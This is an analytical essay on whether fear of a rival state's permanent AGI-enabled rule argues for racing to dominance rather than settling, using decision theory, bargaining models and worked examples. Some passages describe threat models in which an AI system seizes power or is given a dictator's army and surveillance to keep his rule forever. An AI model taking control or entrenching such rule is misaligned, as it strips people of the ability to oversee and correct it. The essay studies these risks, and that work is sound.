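# Fear of a rival's permanent rule as a worst-case argument for seeking AGI dominance

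## Why concave values seem to favour a settlement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at or above human level. A state that reaches it well before its rivals might gain dominance, a lasting ability to impose its terms on everyone else, which gives governments a motive to race. The alternative is a settlement, an agreement under which rival states limit or share AGI and none gains dominance. One would expect the people who care most about avoiding bad futures to prefer a settlement, since a race is a gamble. But fear of a rival can lead the same people to favour racing. If the rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny, or suffering on a vast scale, then perhaps the cautious choice is to make sure of winning. The argument depends on how bad a given country's rule would be, and people will judge that differently.

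A state in this position can bid for dominance or it can settle. Four outcomes matter:

- *Own dominance*: the state reaches AGI first and can impose its terms.
- *A settlement that holds*: neither side gains dominance, and this stays so.
- *Rival lock-in*: the adversary gains dominance and its rule becomes permanent, so that nobody inside or outside it can any longer undo it.
- *AI disaster*: an AI system causes human extinction or a permanent human loss of control, whoever built it.

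A failed bid for dominance can end in a rival's permanent rule or in an AI disaster. The usual argument for settling compares this gamble with a settlement that holds, and it depends on the state's values being concave.

### What the curve is a curve of

Value is concave when it rises more and more slowly as outcomes improve. Suppose a state values its share of the world's resources by the square root of that share, on a scale where owning everything is worth 100. Half of everything is then worth about 71, a quarter is worth 50, and nothing is worth 0. An even gamble between everything and nothing has an expected value of 50, so the state prefers a sure half to the gamble and is indifferent between the gamble and a sure quarter. It would give up the sure half only for a chance of winning everything of at least about 71%. A state with linear value, for which twice the share is twice as good,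 would be indifferent between the sure half and the even gamble.

The assumption of concavity is most natural for resources. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI-driven growth could change the incentives of rivals, including states, uses a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of holdings adds the same amount of value. It argues that if AI multiplies the total a thousandfold, the difference between taking 50% and taking 90% looks small beside the gain from either share. If two rivals start with equal holdings, taking 50% of the enlarged total adds 6.9 on a natural-log scale, and taking 90% adds 7.5.

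A logarithmic value function gives a state less reason to settle than it seems to. Because only ratios matter on a log scale, a state choosing between a sure half and a gamble on 90% or 10% needs about a 73% chance of winning, whether the total has grown a thousandfold or not at all. If a fight would destroy the thousandfold growth, so that a failed bid leaves the state with no more than it started with, the required chance rises to about 92%. The essay treats the risk of conflict as a further reason for restraint, but on these numbers it is most of the reason. The essay also notes that real preferences may be more concave than a logarithm. Most people earning $100,000 a year would care far more about getting a second $100,000 than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million.

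Concavity can also apply to the value of humanity's whole future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses gambles to measure such values. Extinction counts as 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 to someone who finds it as good as an even gamble between the two. Someone whose values are linear in resources would prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia that stays within the solar system. Anyone who finds that preference fanatical probably has values that are concave in resources or have a ceiling.

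But MacAskill also points out that someone who applies a concave curve to the value of the entire universe will behave almost as if the curve were a straight line, because humanity can affect only a tiny part of that value and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Concavity can therefore favour a settlement only if the curve bends noticeably within the range of outcomes that the decision can affect.

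A state's own security differs from wealth. A state that nobody can hurt gains little from becoming stronger, so the value of extra power probably levels off at the top. Lower down, a small loss of power may cause a large loss of security. Half of the world's computing power could leave a state perfectly safe or completely exposed, depending on what the owner of the other half can do with it. A government might therefore want little more wealth and still be desperate for an edge over its rival. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* asserts that states with unequal resources could all be secure against one another, but leaves the question for further work, and it concedes that the value people place on power over others remains a problem. Its case for sharing the gains of growth is much stronger than its case that those who share them would feel safe.

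### Three kinds of caution

A view is downside-focused if it gives more weight to avoiding bad outcomes than to reaching the best ones. Several different views fit this definition, and they are easy to confuse.

Someone with concave values weighs every outcome by its probability and values each further improvement less than the one before. They will still gamble if the odds are good enough.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million disaster counts as much as a likely one.

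Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering. They differ from other views in what they count as bad, and someone who holds one can have any attitude to risk.

Suppose the choice is between a sure 60 and a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 50. The concave chooser, using the square-root curve, takes the gamble. The maximin chooser takes the sure 60 because the gamble's worst outcome is 50. The suffering-focused chooser cannot decide yet because these numbers do not measure how much suffering each outcome contains.

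The confusion of concave values with suffering-focused and maximin views has some basis in the literature. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses "suffering-focused" as an umbrella term and notes that most of the views it covers leave room for other goods. Among the theories that reflect the horror of torture-level suffering, it includes a maximin form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. One of its four motivating ideas is that values other than preventing suffering have diminishing returns, that is, they are concave. A person can easily hold all three attitudes, but they have different implications for a race to AGI.

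### Sixty for certain

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues for a deal using the example of two imaginary factions racing to control the first AGI. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wildlife habitat. The winner can impose its values on the whole future. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for each side.

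Suppose the ecologists care more about species diversity and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists can offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the big animals do not depend on. They can also keep some copies of everything and add robot animals or simulations without the suffering. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as total victory, each side gets 60 for certain, compared with an expected 50 from fighting.

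The extra value arises because each faction satisfies its most important wishes first and gives up what is worth less to it than to the other side. On a graph, the best available deals form a curve that bulges above the straight line of results from fighting. With Tomasik's example formula for such a curve, both sides can have about 62.

Aversion to risk strengthens the case for a settlement. A deal replaces a gamble with a definite outcome, and a party with concave value will accept a smaller expected share to get one, as people pay for insurance. Tomasik's extreme case is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for the rest of the cosmos. Her prospects depend almost entirely on whether a deal goes through, because her own chance of winning everything is tiny. A deal can work even if only one side is cautious, just as an insurance company that hardly minds losing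 a few million dollars willingly trades with customers who would mind.

The terms of a settlement need not be fair. The stronger faction gets more, because neither will accept less than it could expect from fighting on. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of victory, the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for splitting the gains from a deal, gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both do better than the 80 and 20 they could expect from fighting. Tomasik finds the same reasoning in the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, according to which two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement that roughly reflects each one's chance of winning.

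Two governments with secret AI programmes are unlikely to have perfect information. If each believes that it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand a deal worth at least 70 to it, but on Tomasik's curve a deal worth 70 to the welfarists is worth only 51 to the ecologists. The bargain then fails, even though both sides would gain from it at the true odds. Each side also has a motive to exaggerate its strength. A side that expects to grow stronger may hold out for better terms later. This is sometimes wise, but Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that on the stock market by 2012.

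Some parties should refuse a deal even when both sides agree on the odds of winning a fight. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A deal for half of the available matter gives this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while a fight with an even chance of winning all the matter has an expected value of half the maximum, so the agent prefers to fight. He thinks such agents are rare. If value is linear in the amount of matter and the two sides' aims are completely incompatible, a deal is no better or worse for either side than a fight, in expectation.

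Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the linear case more attention. The essay, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines bargains between people with different moral views. It finds mutual gains especially unlikely when both sides have value that is linear in resources and give the distant future full weight. Each side will usually want all available resources arranged in one very specific way, and few arrangements serve both. People whose value is less than linear are easier to satisfy. One group might be content with a utopia in the Milky Way while another wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second group can hand over the Milky Way while giving up almost nothing, since MacAskill estimates that humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies.

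Concavity therefore helps a negotiator in two ways, because it gives a party a reason to want a deal and lets others win that party's consent by offering it less. But Forethought also gives reasons to doubt that concavity will last. People satisfy their most quickly sated wants first, so as they grow richer they spend a larger share on wants that never level off. For example, someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. A bargain could therefore be easier to strike before AGI makes everyone rich than afterwards.

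It also matters whether the parties want different things. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both prize worship but disagree about which deity to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob each have more to gain from bargaining with Claudia than with each other. Two states that both want to be the leading power look like Annie and Bob. They can divide wealth, territory and access to AI systems, and each may prize different parts of these, as with the ecologists' animals, but they cannot both be the leading power.

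### What the sixty leaves out

Tomasik's numbers rest on two assumptions that a state facing a feared rival may not be able to make.

One assumption behind this argument is that losing has zero value. That fits an ecologist whose forests disappear, but it describes permanent tyranny poorly, since outcomes can be worse than zero. MacAskill considers views on which good outcomes have a maximum value but bad outcomes can get worse without limit, and he finds any meaningful lower limit implausible. Bargaining can also produce outcomes below zero, because one party may threaten to create what another most abhors. He calculates that if bad things weigh a hundred times as much as good ones, carrying out such threats with 1% of all resources is enough to make the whole future worse than nothing.

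Yet making defeat worse does not, by itself, weaken the case for a guaranteed compromise; it strengthens it. If losing is valued at −1,000 and the rest of the example is unchanged, the even fight has an expected value of −450, while the deal still yields 60.

Much therefore depends on the other assumption, that a settlement is safe once made. Tomasik acknowledges that his trades need robust mechanisms to uphold them, like the contracts and courts of peaceful societies, and that these are much harder to come by in the "wild west" of AI development. He likens the race for the first AGI to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which a cheated party has no later round to retaliate in. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could one day make contracts iron-clad, but rival states would have to trust each other before they had it. If settling carries a greater risk of a rival's permanent rule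 than bidding for dominance does, and that outcome is bad enough, the cautious state has a reason to race.

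## How a rival's victory could become permanent

A rival that reached AGI first would still have to take three steps to rule the world permanently. It would have to turn its lead in AI into military and economic superiority, use that superiority to control other states, and keep that control despite all the forces that have ended earlier tyrannies. A state that would race to prevent this outcome needs to know how likely each step is, because permanent rule can be no more likely than the least likely step.

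### The argument for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that AGI will lead to superintelligence, AI much smarter than the smartest human scientists. He thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would give a state complete military dominance. A dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries and replace his own soldiers and police with robots that never disobey. Past dictatorships all ended, but he writes that superintelligence could remove "basically all historical threats to a dictator's rule".

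Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes. His case does not depend on American values being superior, and it implies that a permanent regime would be a disaster even if its values were fairly good. The same reasoning counts against permanent American rule, and he warns that anyone who holds superintelligence will face a "terrible temptation" to use it.

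He has little hope for a settlement. By the time both governments take AI seriously enough to want a safety treaty, he argues, both will also believe that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good, and each will be tempted to break any agreement. But a comfortable lead would let the United States use some of that time for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment.

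Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants democracies to lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use a lead in AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. He returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Amodei thinks AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" may be the most serious threat to national security in a century. According to Semafor, he fears that the AI itself could seize power, that autocratic states could use it for repression, or that individuals could use it to make bioweapons. A commentary from the UIC Law Library highlights his warnings about swarms of millions or billions of armed drones and about AI that can break into any computer system in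 the world. Amodei wants democracies to outpace autocracies while taking enough care to avoid catastrophe, but The Decoder points out that his own company's products could strengthen autocracy at home.

His company, Anthropic, takes the same position. *2028* (2026), a policy paper it published in May, calls it essential that the US and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The paper argues that AI will soon make repression possible on an unprecedented scale and could even alter the balance of power among nations. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain from policies that hold them back. The paper's stated reasons are more modest than Aschenbrenner's, since a shift in the balance of power falls far short of permanent world rule.

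Similar claims appear in military circles. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes Mark Esper, who reportedly said as US Secretary of Defense that the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years". *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race but warns that any winner would still face existential risks. Neither Esper's remark nor the article makes a case that a victory would be permanent.

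### How long a lead lasts

Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years but no great advantage in numbers destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of a few months could be too if AI systems improve fast enough.

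How far a state falls behind in weapons depends largely on how much AI speeds up research. If AI does a decade of weapons research in a year, a state that is one year behind in AI is ten years behind in weapons, instead of the one year it would be at the usual pace of research. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or the many frictions that could slow progress, but he doubts that they would save a military that lacks superintelligence.

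It also matters whether the loser can reach superintelligence later. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year in countries with superintelligence. Suppose the leader's economy grows by 30% a year and the follower's by 3%. After two years, the leader's economy has grown by about 60% relative to the follower's. If the follower then reaches superintelligence and grows just as fast, the leader keeps that advantage but doesn't add to it, and the advantage is large but not overwhelming. If the follower never gets there, the leader's economy grows tenfold relative to the follower's in a decade.

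Aschenbrenner's own account gives reasons to expect that followers will catch up. China, he wrote in 2024, could build power plants faster than the US and steal American algorithms or even the finished AI. If AI is that easy to steal, others could steal it from China too. China would keep a lead only if it guarded its secrets much better than the American companies he criticises, though a closed dictatorship might well do that. 80,000 Hours likewise expects that a state could reinvent, buy, copy or steal the relevant technology after someone else invented it.

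Governments have not acted as though a few months would decide everything. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Governments can be slow to see a danger, so this is weak evidence about the value of a lead, but it does count against his picture of two states mobilising as if for war.

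A leader could also try to make a short lead last by sabotaging the follower's data centres before it caught up. The leader would have to be willing to attack a rival that might be a nuclear-armed state.

### From superiority to control

After the 100-hour war, the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power. It had destroyed much of his army without gaining control of his country, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

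Aschenbrenner thinks that a country leading in superintelligence could probably destroy even a nuclear arsenal before its owner could use it. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Mouse-sized drones could cross the border and sabotage the other side's nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. To show what missile defence can already do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. That rate is excellent against conventional warheads, but the three missiles that get through could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads.

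The leader would therefore need to succeed almost perfectly at the first attempt, in an operation it could never rehearse against the real target. Even if it had the means, it might not trust them to work. The loser would probably notice the drone and interceptor factories being built, and could hide its weapons better or threaten war while it still could. 80,000 Hours suggests that a leader might not need force, because threats alone could make other states adopt its policies or hand over critical systems. This is much more plausible against states that cannot threaten it in return.

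From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. They looked like a decisive weapon, but the United States did not use them to gain control over the Soviet Union, its main rival. It neither disarmed the Soviets nor stopped them from building a bomb of their own. This is only a partial precedent for AGI, which might be far more useful to its owner than a small stock of bombs because it could keep improving all the owner's other weapons.

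A rival may also not want to rule beyond its borders. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the CCP's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. He infers the danger from its record, including its repression of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong, its threats against a free neighbouring nation and its wish for a China-centred world order. Most of this record concerns people the party rules or claims to rule, so it is weak evidence of how the party would treat distant countries. The wish for a China-centred order is better evidence of wider ambitions, though a state can lead such an order without governing its other members.

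Wars of conquest have become rare. 80,000 Hours finds almost no explicit attempts to take over large territories in nearly 50 years, but adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine is worrying and that 50 years is a short time in history. The British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land and people, and in the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist governments.

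Even a leading state that didn't want an empire might seek some control over other states to protect itself. Its lead would end if another state built AGI, so it might insist on inspecting every large data centre in the world. Control over one technology might fall far short of tyranny, but a later and worse government would inherit the inspection system.

A tyranny could become permanent without ruling the world. 80,000 Hours considers a case in which the government of one large country uses surveillance and AI to keep control of its own population indefinitely. It would not have to reach AGI first, since it could copy or steal the technology later. Beating it to AGI would therefore prevent this outcome only if the winner was prepared to use its dominance to intervene.

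### What has ended earlier tyrannies

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether totalitarian regimes can last. The main ones did not last long. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich survived for less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan says the deep question is whether this short duration was inherent or accidental. Such regimes are probably not a global catastrophic risk if they always fall quickly, but if the earlier ones were just unlucky, later dictators could learn from their mistakes.

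Caplan thinks succession is the key to a regime's survival, because each leader has to hand power to someone who will keep the system going. A totalitarian state with free neighbours falls behind them if it shuts out demoralising ideas from outside, but letting those ideas in exposes its future leaders to them, and a reformer may eventually reach the top. On Econlib (2009), Caplan attributes the end of Soviet rule to Mikhail Gorbachev's fumbled reforms and gives Ronald Reagan's arms build-up little credit. He argues that Soviet communism could have lasted forever with strict internal security and nuclear weapons.

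AI could free a regime from this dilemma. AIs could do the research needed to keep its technology up to date, so no future leader would have to learn from foreigners, and an AI could take over when the ruler died. Earlier rulers who wanted to stay in power forever had to rely on medicine. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of state dollars on extending life, which reportedly resulted in a yogurt drink. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI control of the army, the surveillance system and the country's cyber forces, and orders it to keep pursuing his goals after he dies. Error-correcting software would undo accidental changes to the AI, extra copies would protect it from loss, and it would move to new hardware as the old wore out.

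*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most extensive discussion of such schemes that 80,000 Hours has seen. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or more. This claim is about what a determined ruler could do and leaves open whether any ruler will do it.

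A ruler who wanted an AI successor would first have to give it the right goals. Error correction can preserve a goal, but it cannot fix a mistake in the original or ensure that the AI will apply the goal as the ruler would have wished in circumstances he never imagined. A serious failure in either respect could cause an AI disaster. The claim that a rival could make its rule permanent this way therefore assumes that the rival can reliably control advanced AI.

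Popular revolt may have been a weaker check on dictators than people often assume. The economist Ludwig von Mises held that dictators must follow public opinion or be overthrown. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, replies that Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline them. AI could weaken this check further. Aschenbrenner imagines systems that assess every citizen for dissent, with near-perfect lie detection. 80,000 Hours notes that new technologies could also help people share information and organise resistance, but if Caplan is right, a dictator would have little to fear from that resistance.

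Soldiers can bring down a regime by refusing to fight for it. The New York Review of Books (1991) compared the failed coup by communist hard-liners in Moscow that year with the 1989 crackdown in Beijing. The chief reformer there, Deng Xiaoping, sided with the hard-liners and had just enough authority to overcome divisions in the military. If Gorbachev had sided with the plotters, the Soviet system might have survived. An army of obedient robots would have no such divisions. This seems the most plausible way for AI to protect a dictator, because it requires only machines that follow orders, whereas an AI successor would have to govern for centuries. The engineers who maintain the robots could still refuse to help, but AI might replace them too.

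Other states have also destroyed tyrannies. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Like the Nazis, they lost power by losing a war. A rival that controlled every other state would have no foreign army to fear, but one that controlled only its own region would still have to compete with other states. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition can push the world in directions almost nobody would have chosen, as it did with the rise of agriculture. According to the paper, it is hard to see what could prevent this other than a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders. Nuclear weapons already give some of that advantage to any regime that has them. They make it harder for the winner of an AGI race to rule the loser, but also harder for anyone to free the people of a nuclear-armed tyranny.

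Finally, a regime's values may drift as one generation replaces another. In an online discussion titled *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, one participant argues that heredity almost always disrupts grand plans within a few generations, through bad choices of mate, genetic drift and regression to the mean. He asks how oppression could plausibly last for more than a hundred generations. The discussion also includes the counterargument that technology could outpace slow biological processes, and that a world government could use genetic engineering to make people docile. An AI ruler would have no heirs, so the argument from heredity could apply only to its subjects.

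### Whether anyone could know that a regime was permanent

No regime has ever come close to lasting forever, so the case for permanence rests on theory. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because it could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he names this claim about stability as one of the weakest points of his argument. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The later report by Riedel and his co-authors fills part of that gap.

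A regime is locked in only if it will never fall, and no period of stability can prove that it won't. A government that had lasted a thousand years could still fall in the next ten. Rulers' own predictions are unreliable too. The Nazis said their Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. A state that races to build AGI because it fears a rival's permanent rule is acting on a forecast that nobody could confirm even after the rival had won.

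The argument may only require that the rival's rule last a very long time. Caplan's estimates concern a world government that lasts a thousand years or more, which is as bad as forever for anyone who cares mainly about the next few generations. The difference between very long and permanent rule matters when comparing rival lock-in with extinction, because a civilisation could recover after a thousand years of tyranny but not after extinction.

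### Multiplying the links

80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3% chance that some leader or group will entrench itself in power in the next century. It gets this figure by multiplying a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group will then try it, and a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage and succeed. The organisation is very unsure of all three numbers, and the 5% is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

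The 0.3% figure covers every leader and group, whether or not they reach AGI first. A government deciding whether to race needs to know how likely lock-in is if one particular rival wins. That probability could be much higher, because a rival that had won would already have overcome some of the main obstacles.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. Technology changes his estimate less. If genetic screening for personality traits becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the chance at 3% where parents remain free to choose and 10% where governments regulate it extensively. He admits that these are guesses, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never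 lost a night's sleep over the danger. But the 250-fold gap between 0.1% and 25% shows how much he relies on independent states to keep tyranny from lasting. He fears that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes will lead people to accept a world government. A bid for dominance by any one state raises a similar danger because it would also weaken other states' independence.

As an illustration only, suppose that a rival has reached AGI first. Say there is a 50% chance that its lead becomes superiority, a 50% chance that superiority becomes control over other states, and a 50% chance that control becomes permanent. If these chances are independent, the rival has only a 12.5% chance of gaining permanent control, even though none of the steps looks unlikely.

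The three steps are probably not independent, however. Very fast progress in AI would lengthen the effective lead, make it easier to overcome a nuclear deterrent and give a dictator better tools for staying in power. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that each step has a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three happening is about 73% with fast progress and 0.1% with slow progress. The average is about 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% it would be if the steps were independent. Two people who disagree only about how fast AI will advance could therefore give very different estimates of the chance of rival lock-in. Neither could use evidence about the speed of AI to judge whether the rival wants to rule other countries.

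## When aversion to the worst case favours dominance

A state that fears a rival's permanent rule faces that risk whether it races or settles. The rival might win the race, or it might sign a settlement, cheat, and reach AGI while the state holds back. Whether the fear is a reason to race depends on how these two risks compare and on what else the state gives up by racing.

### The condition

A scale of value needs two fixed points, so let an AI disaster be worth 0 and the state's own dominance be worth 1. A settlement that holds is then worth s, and rival lock-in is worth −K. Zero is a natural value for the disaster, since MacAskill also treats human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI as futures worth roughly nothing.

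| Outcome | Value | Probability under a bid | Probability under a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dominance | 1 | p_dominance | 0 |
| Settlement holds | s | 0 | q_holds |
| AI disaster | 0 | p_disaster | q_disaster |
| Rival lock-in | −K | p_lock-in | q_lock-in |

The bid has an expected value of p_dominance − K·p_lock-in. The settlement has an expected value of s·q_holds − K·q_lock-in. Rearranging, the bid is better when

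K(q_lock-in − p_lock-in) > s·q_holds − p_dominance.

The left side is what the bid gains by making rival lock-in less likely, and the right side is what it gives up in good outcomes.

K appears only on the left, where it multiplies a difference between two probabilities. Raising K therefore favours whichever option, the bid or the settlement, carries the smaller chance of rival lock-in, and a large enough K will make that option the better one. If the chances are equal, K makes no difference. Believing that the rival's rule would be terrible therefore doesn't give someone a reason to race until they have compared the two probabilities. In Tomasik's example of the ecologists and the welfarists, q_lock-in was zero, so a larger K could only favour the deal.

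A person whose K is 1 finds an AI disaster as good as an even gamble between their own side's dominance and rival lock-in. A person whose K is 3 would accept a gamble between those two outcomes in place of the disaster only if the chance of dominance were at least 75%. Someone who would rather live under the rival than see an AI disaster has a negative K, and for them the disaster is the worst outcome. An s of 0.9 means that a settlement that holds is as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of own-side dominance and a 10% chance of disaster. Most people who want to race will put s below 1, but a citizen who distrusts their own government might put it above 1.

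The chance that a rival's victory would become permanent affects both lock-in probabilities. In the earlier three-step illustration, that chance was 12.5% if the steps were independent and about 36.5% if they all depended on the speed of AI progress. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of reaching AGI first if the state races and a 50% chance if it settles. Settling then raises the chance of rival lock-in by 2.5 percentage points using the 12.5% figure and by 7.3 points using the 36.5% figure. If the right side of the inequality stays the same, K must be about three times as large with the 12.5% figure to justify the bid.

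### A worked example

In this invented example, one's own dominance is worth 100, a settlement that holds is worth 90, an AI disaster 0 and rival lock-in −100.

| Outcome | Value | Bid | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dominance | 100 | 55% | 0% |
| Settlement holds | 90 | 0% | 75% |
| AI disaster | 0 | 35% | 5% |
| Rival lock-in | −100 | 10% | 20% |

The settlement has an expected value of 67.5 − 20 = 47.5, slightly better than the bid's 55 − 10 = 45.

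Now suppose the state counts losses three times as heavily, so rival lock-in is worth −300. The value of the bid falls to 25 and the value of the settlement falls to 7.5. The settlement loses more because it carries twice the chance of rival lock-in. The two options are equally good when the weight on losses is 1.25, so even a mild extra aversion to the rival's rule favours the bid. The bid is then preferred even though it has a 45% chance of ending in one of the two catastrophes, compared with 25% for the settlement.

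The answer changes if the values of the two catastrophes are swapped, so that an AI disaster is worth −100 and rival lock-in is worth 0. The settlement then scores 62.5 and the bid scores 20. With losses tripled, the settlement scores 52.5 and the bid scores −50. Weighting losses heavily favoured the bid before, but now it strongly favours the settlement, because an AI disaster is seven times as likely under the bid. Two people who agree on the probabilities and are equally averse to the worst case can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about which outcome is worst.

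When rival lock-in is again the worst outcome, the result is very sensitive to how safe the settlement is. Suppose each percentage point taken off the settlement's chance of rival lock-in is added to its chance of holding, and nothing else changes.

| Chance of rival lock-in under the settlement | Weight on losses above which the bid is better |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 15% | 3.4 |
| 12% | 9.85 |
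| 11% | 20.6 |
| 10% or less | none |

A drop from 20% to 12% makes the required weight almost eight times as large. At 10% the bid no longer makes the rival's rule less likely, so no weight on losses can favour it. Nobody can forecast a rival's behaviour accurately enough to distinguish 12% from 10%, yet a very heavy weight on losses makes the choice depend on differences that small.

### Two effects of curvature

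In the example, a settlement that holds was worth 90 and own dominance 100. A state whose value levels off sooner might value that settlement at 98. The settlement's good outcome then contributes 73.5 instead of 67.5, and the weight at which the bid becomes better rises from 1.25 to 1.85. Curvature among good outcomes therefore favours settling, which is the usual conclusion from concave values.

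This effect soon reaches a limit. If the state values a settlement as much as its own dominance, the switch moves to a weight of 2, and it can move higher only if the state prefers settlement to dominance. Curvature among bad outcomes has no such limit, because rival lock-in can always be given more weight. In this example, that curvature favours the bid because the bid makes the worst outcome less likely.

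One smooth curve can produce both effects. Suppose the four outcomes have scores of 1, 0.9, 0 and −1, and the value of a score x is proportional to 1 − e^(−ax), where a larger a means a more sharply curved function. When a is 0.3 and own dominance is again worth 100, a settlement that holds rises from 90 to about 91.3, while rival lock-in falls from −100 to about −135. Bidding for dominance is already very slightly better than settling, because the fall in the value of rival lock-in outweighs the rise in the value of a settlement that holds.

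As risk aversion increases, the preferred option can still switch back and forth before it settles. Four advisers might all accept the probabilities in the example and value own dominance at 100 and an AI disaster at 0. Each adviser after the first is more risk averse than the one before, in the usual technical sense that their value function is a concave transformation of the previous adviser's.

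| Adviser | Settlement holds | Rival lock-in | Value of the bid | Value of settling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | −100 | 45 | 47.5 | Settle |
| B | 90 | −150 | 40 | 37.5 | Bid |
| C | 98 | −165 | 38.5 | 40.5 | Settle |
| D | 98 | −300 | 25 | 13.5 | Bid |

B differs from A only in fearing the rival more. C is more cautious than B, mainly because it sees little to gain from going beyond a settlement, so it makes the same choice as A. D shares C's view of the good outcomes but fears the rival much more. Which option a "more cautious" government would choose therefore depends on whether its caution comes from fearing the rival more or from seeing less to gain beyond a settlement.

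### When everyone with concave values agrees

All these advisers would agree when one option has what economists call second-order stochastic dominance over another, meaning that everyone with an increasing, concave value function finds the first at least as good as the second. This sense of dominance is unrelated to political dominance. The idea dates from around 1970, and *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) credits it to Hadar and Russell and to Rothschild and Stiglitz.

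*Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) gives the standard test. For each level of value t, take the probability that an option ends at t or below. Then add up these probabilities from the bottom of the scale to some level a:

∫ P(outcome ≤ t) dt, from −∞ to a.

For one option to second-order stochastically dominate another, its total must be no larger than the other's at every level a. The worked example uses the following probabilities.

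| Level of value t | Bid ends at t or below | Settlement ends at t or below |
|---|---|---|
| From −100 up to 0 | 10% | 20% |
| From 0 up to 90 | 45% | 25% |
| From 90 up to 100 | 45% | 100% |

Up to a level of 0, the total is 10 for the bid and 20 for the settlement, so the settlement fails the test. Up to 90, the total is 50.5 for the bid and 42.5 for the settlement, so the bid fails it too. People with concave values therefore won't all prefer the same option.

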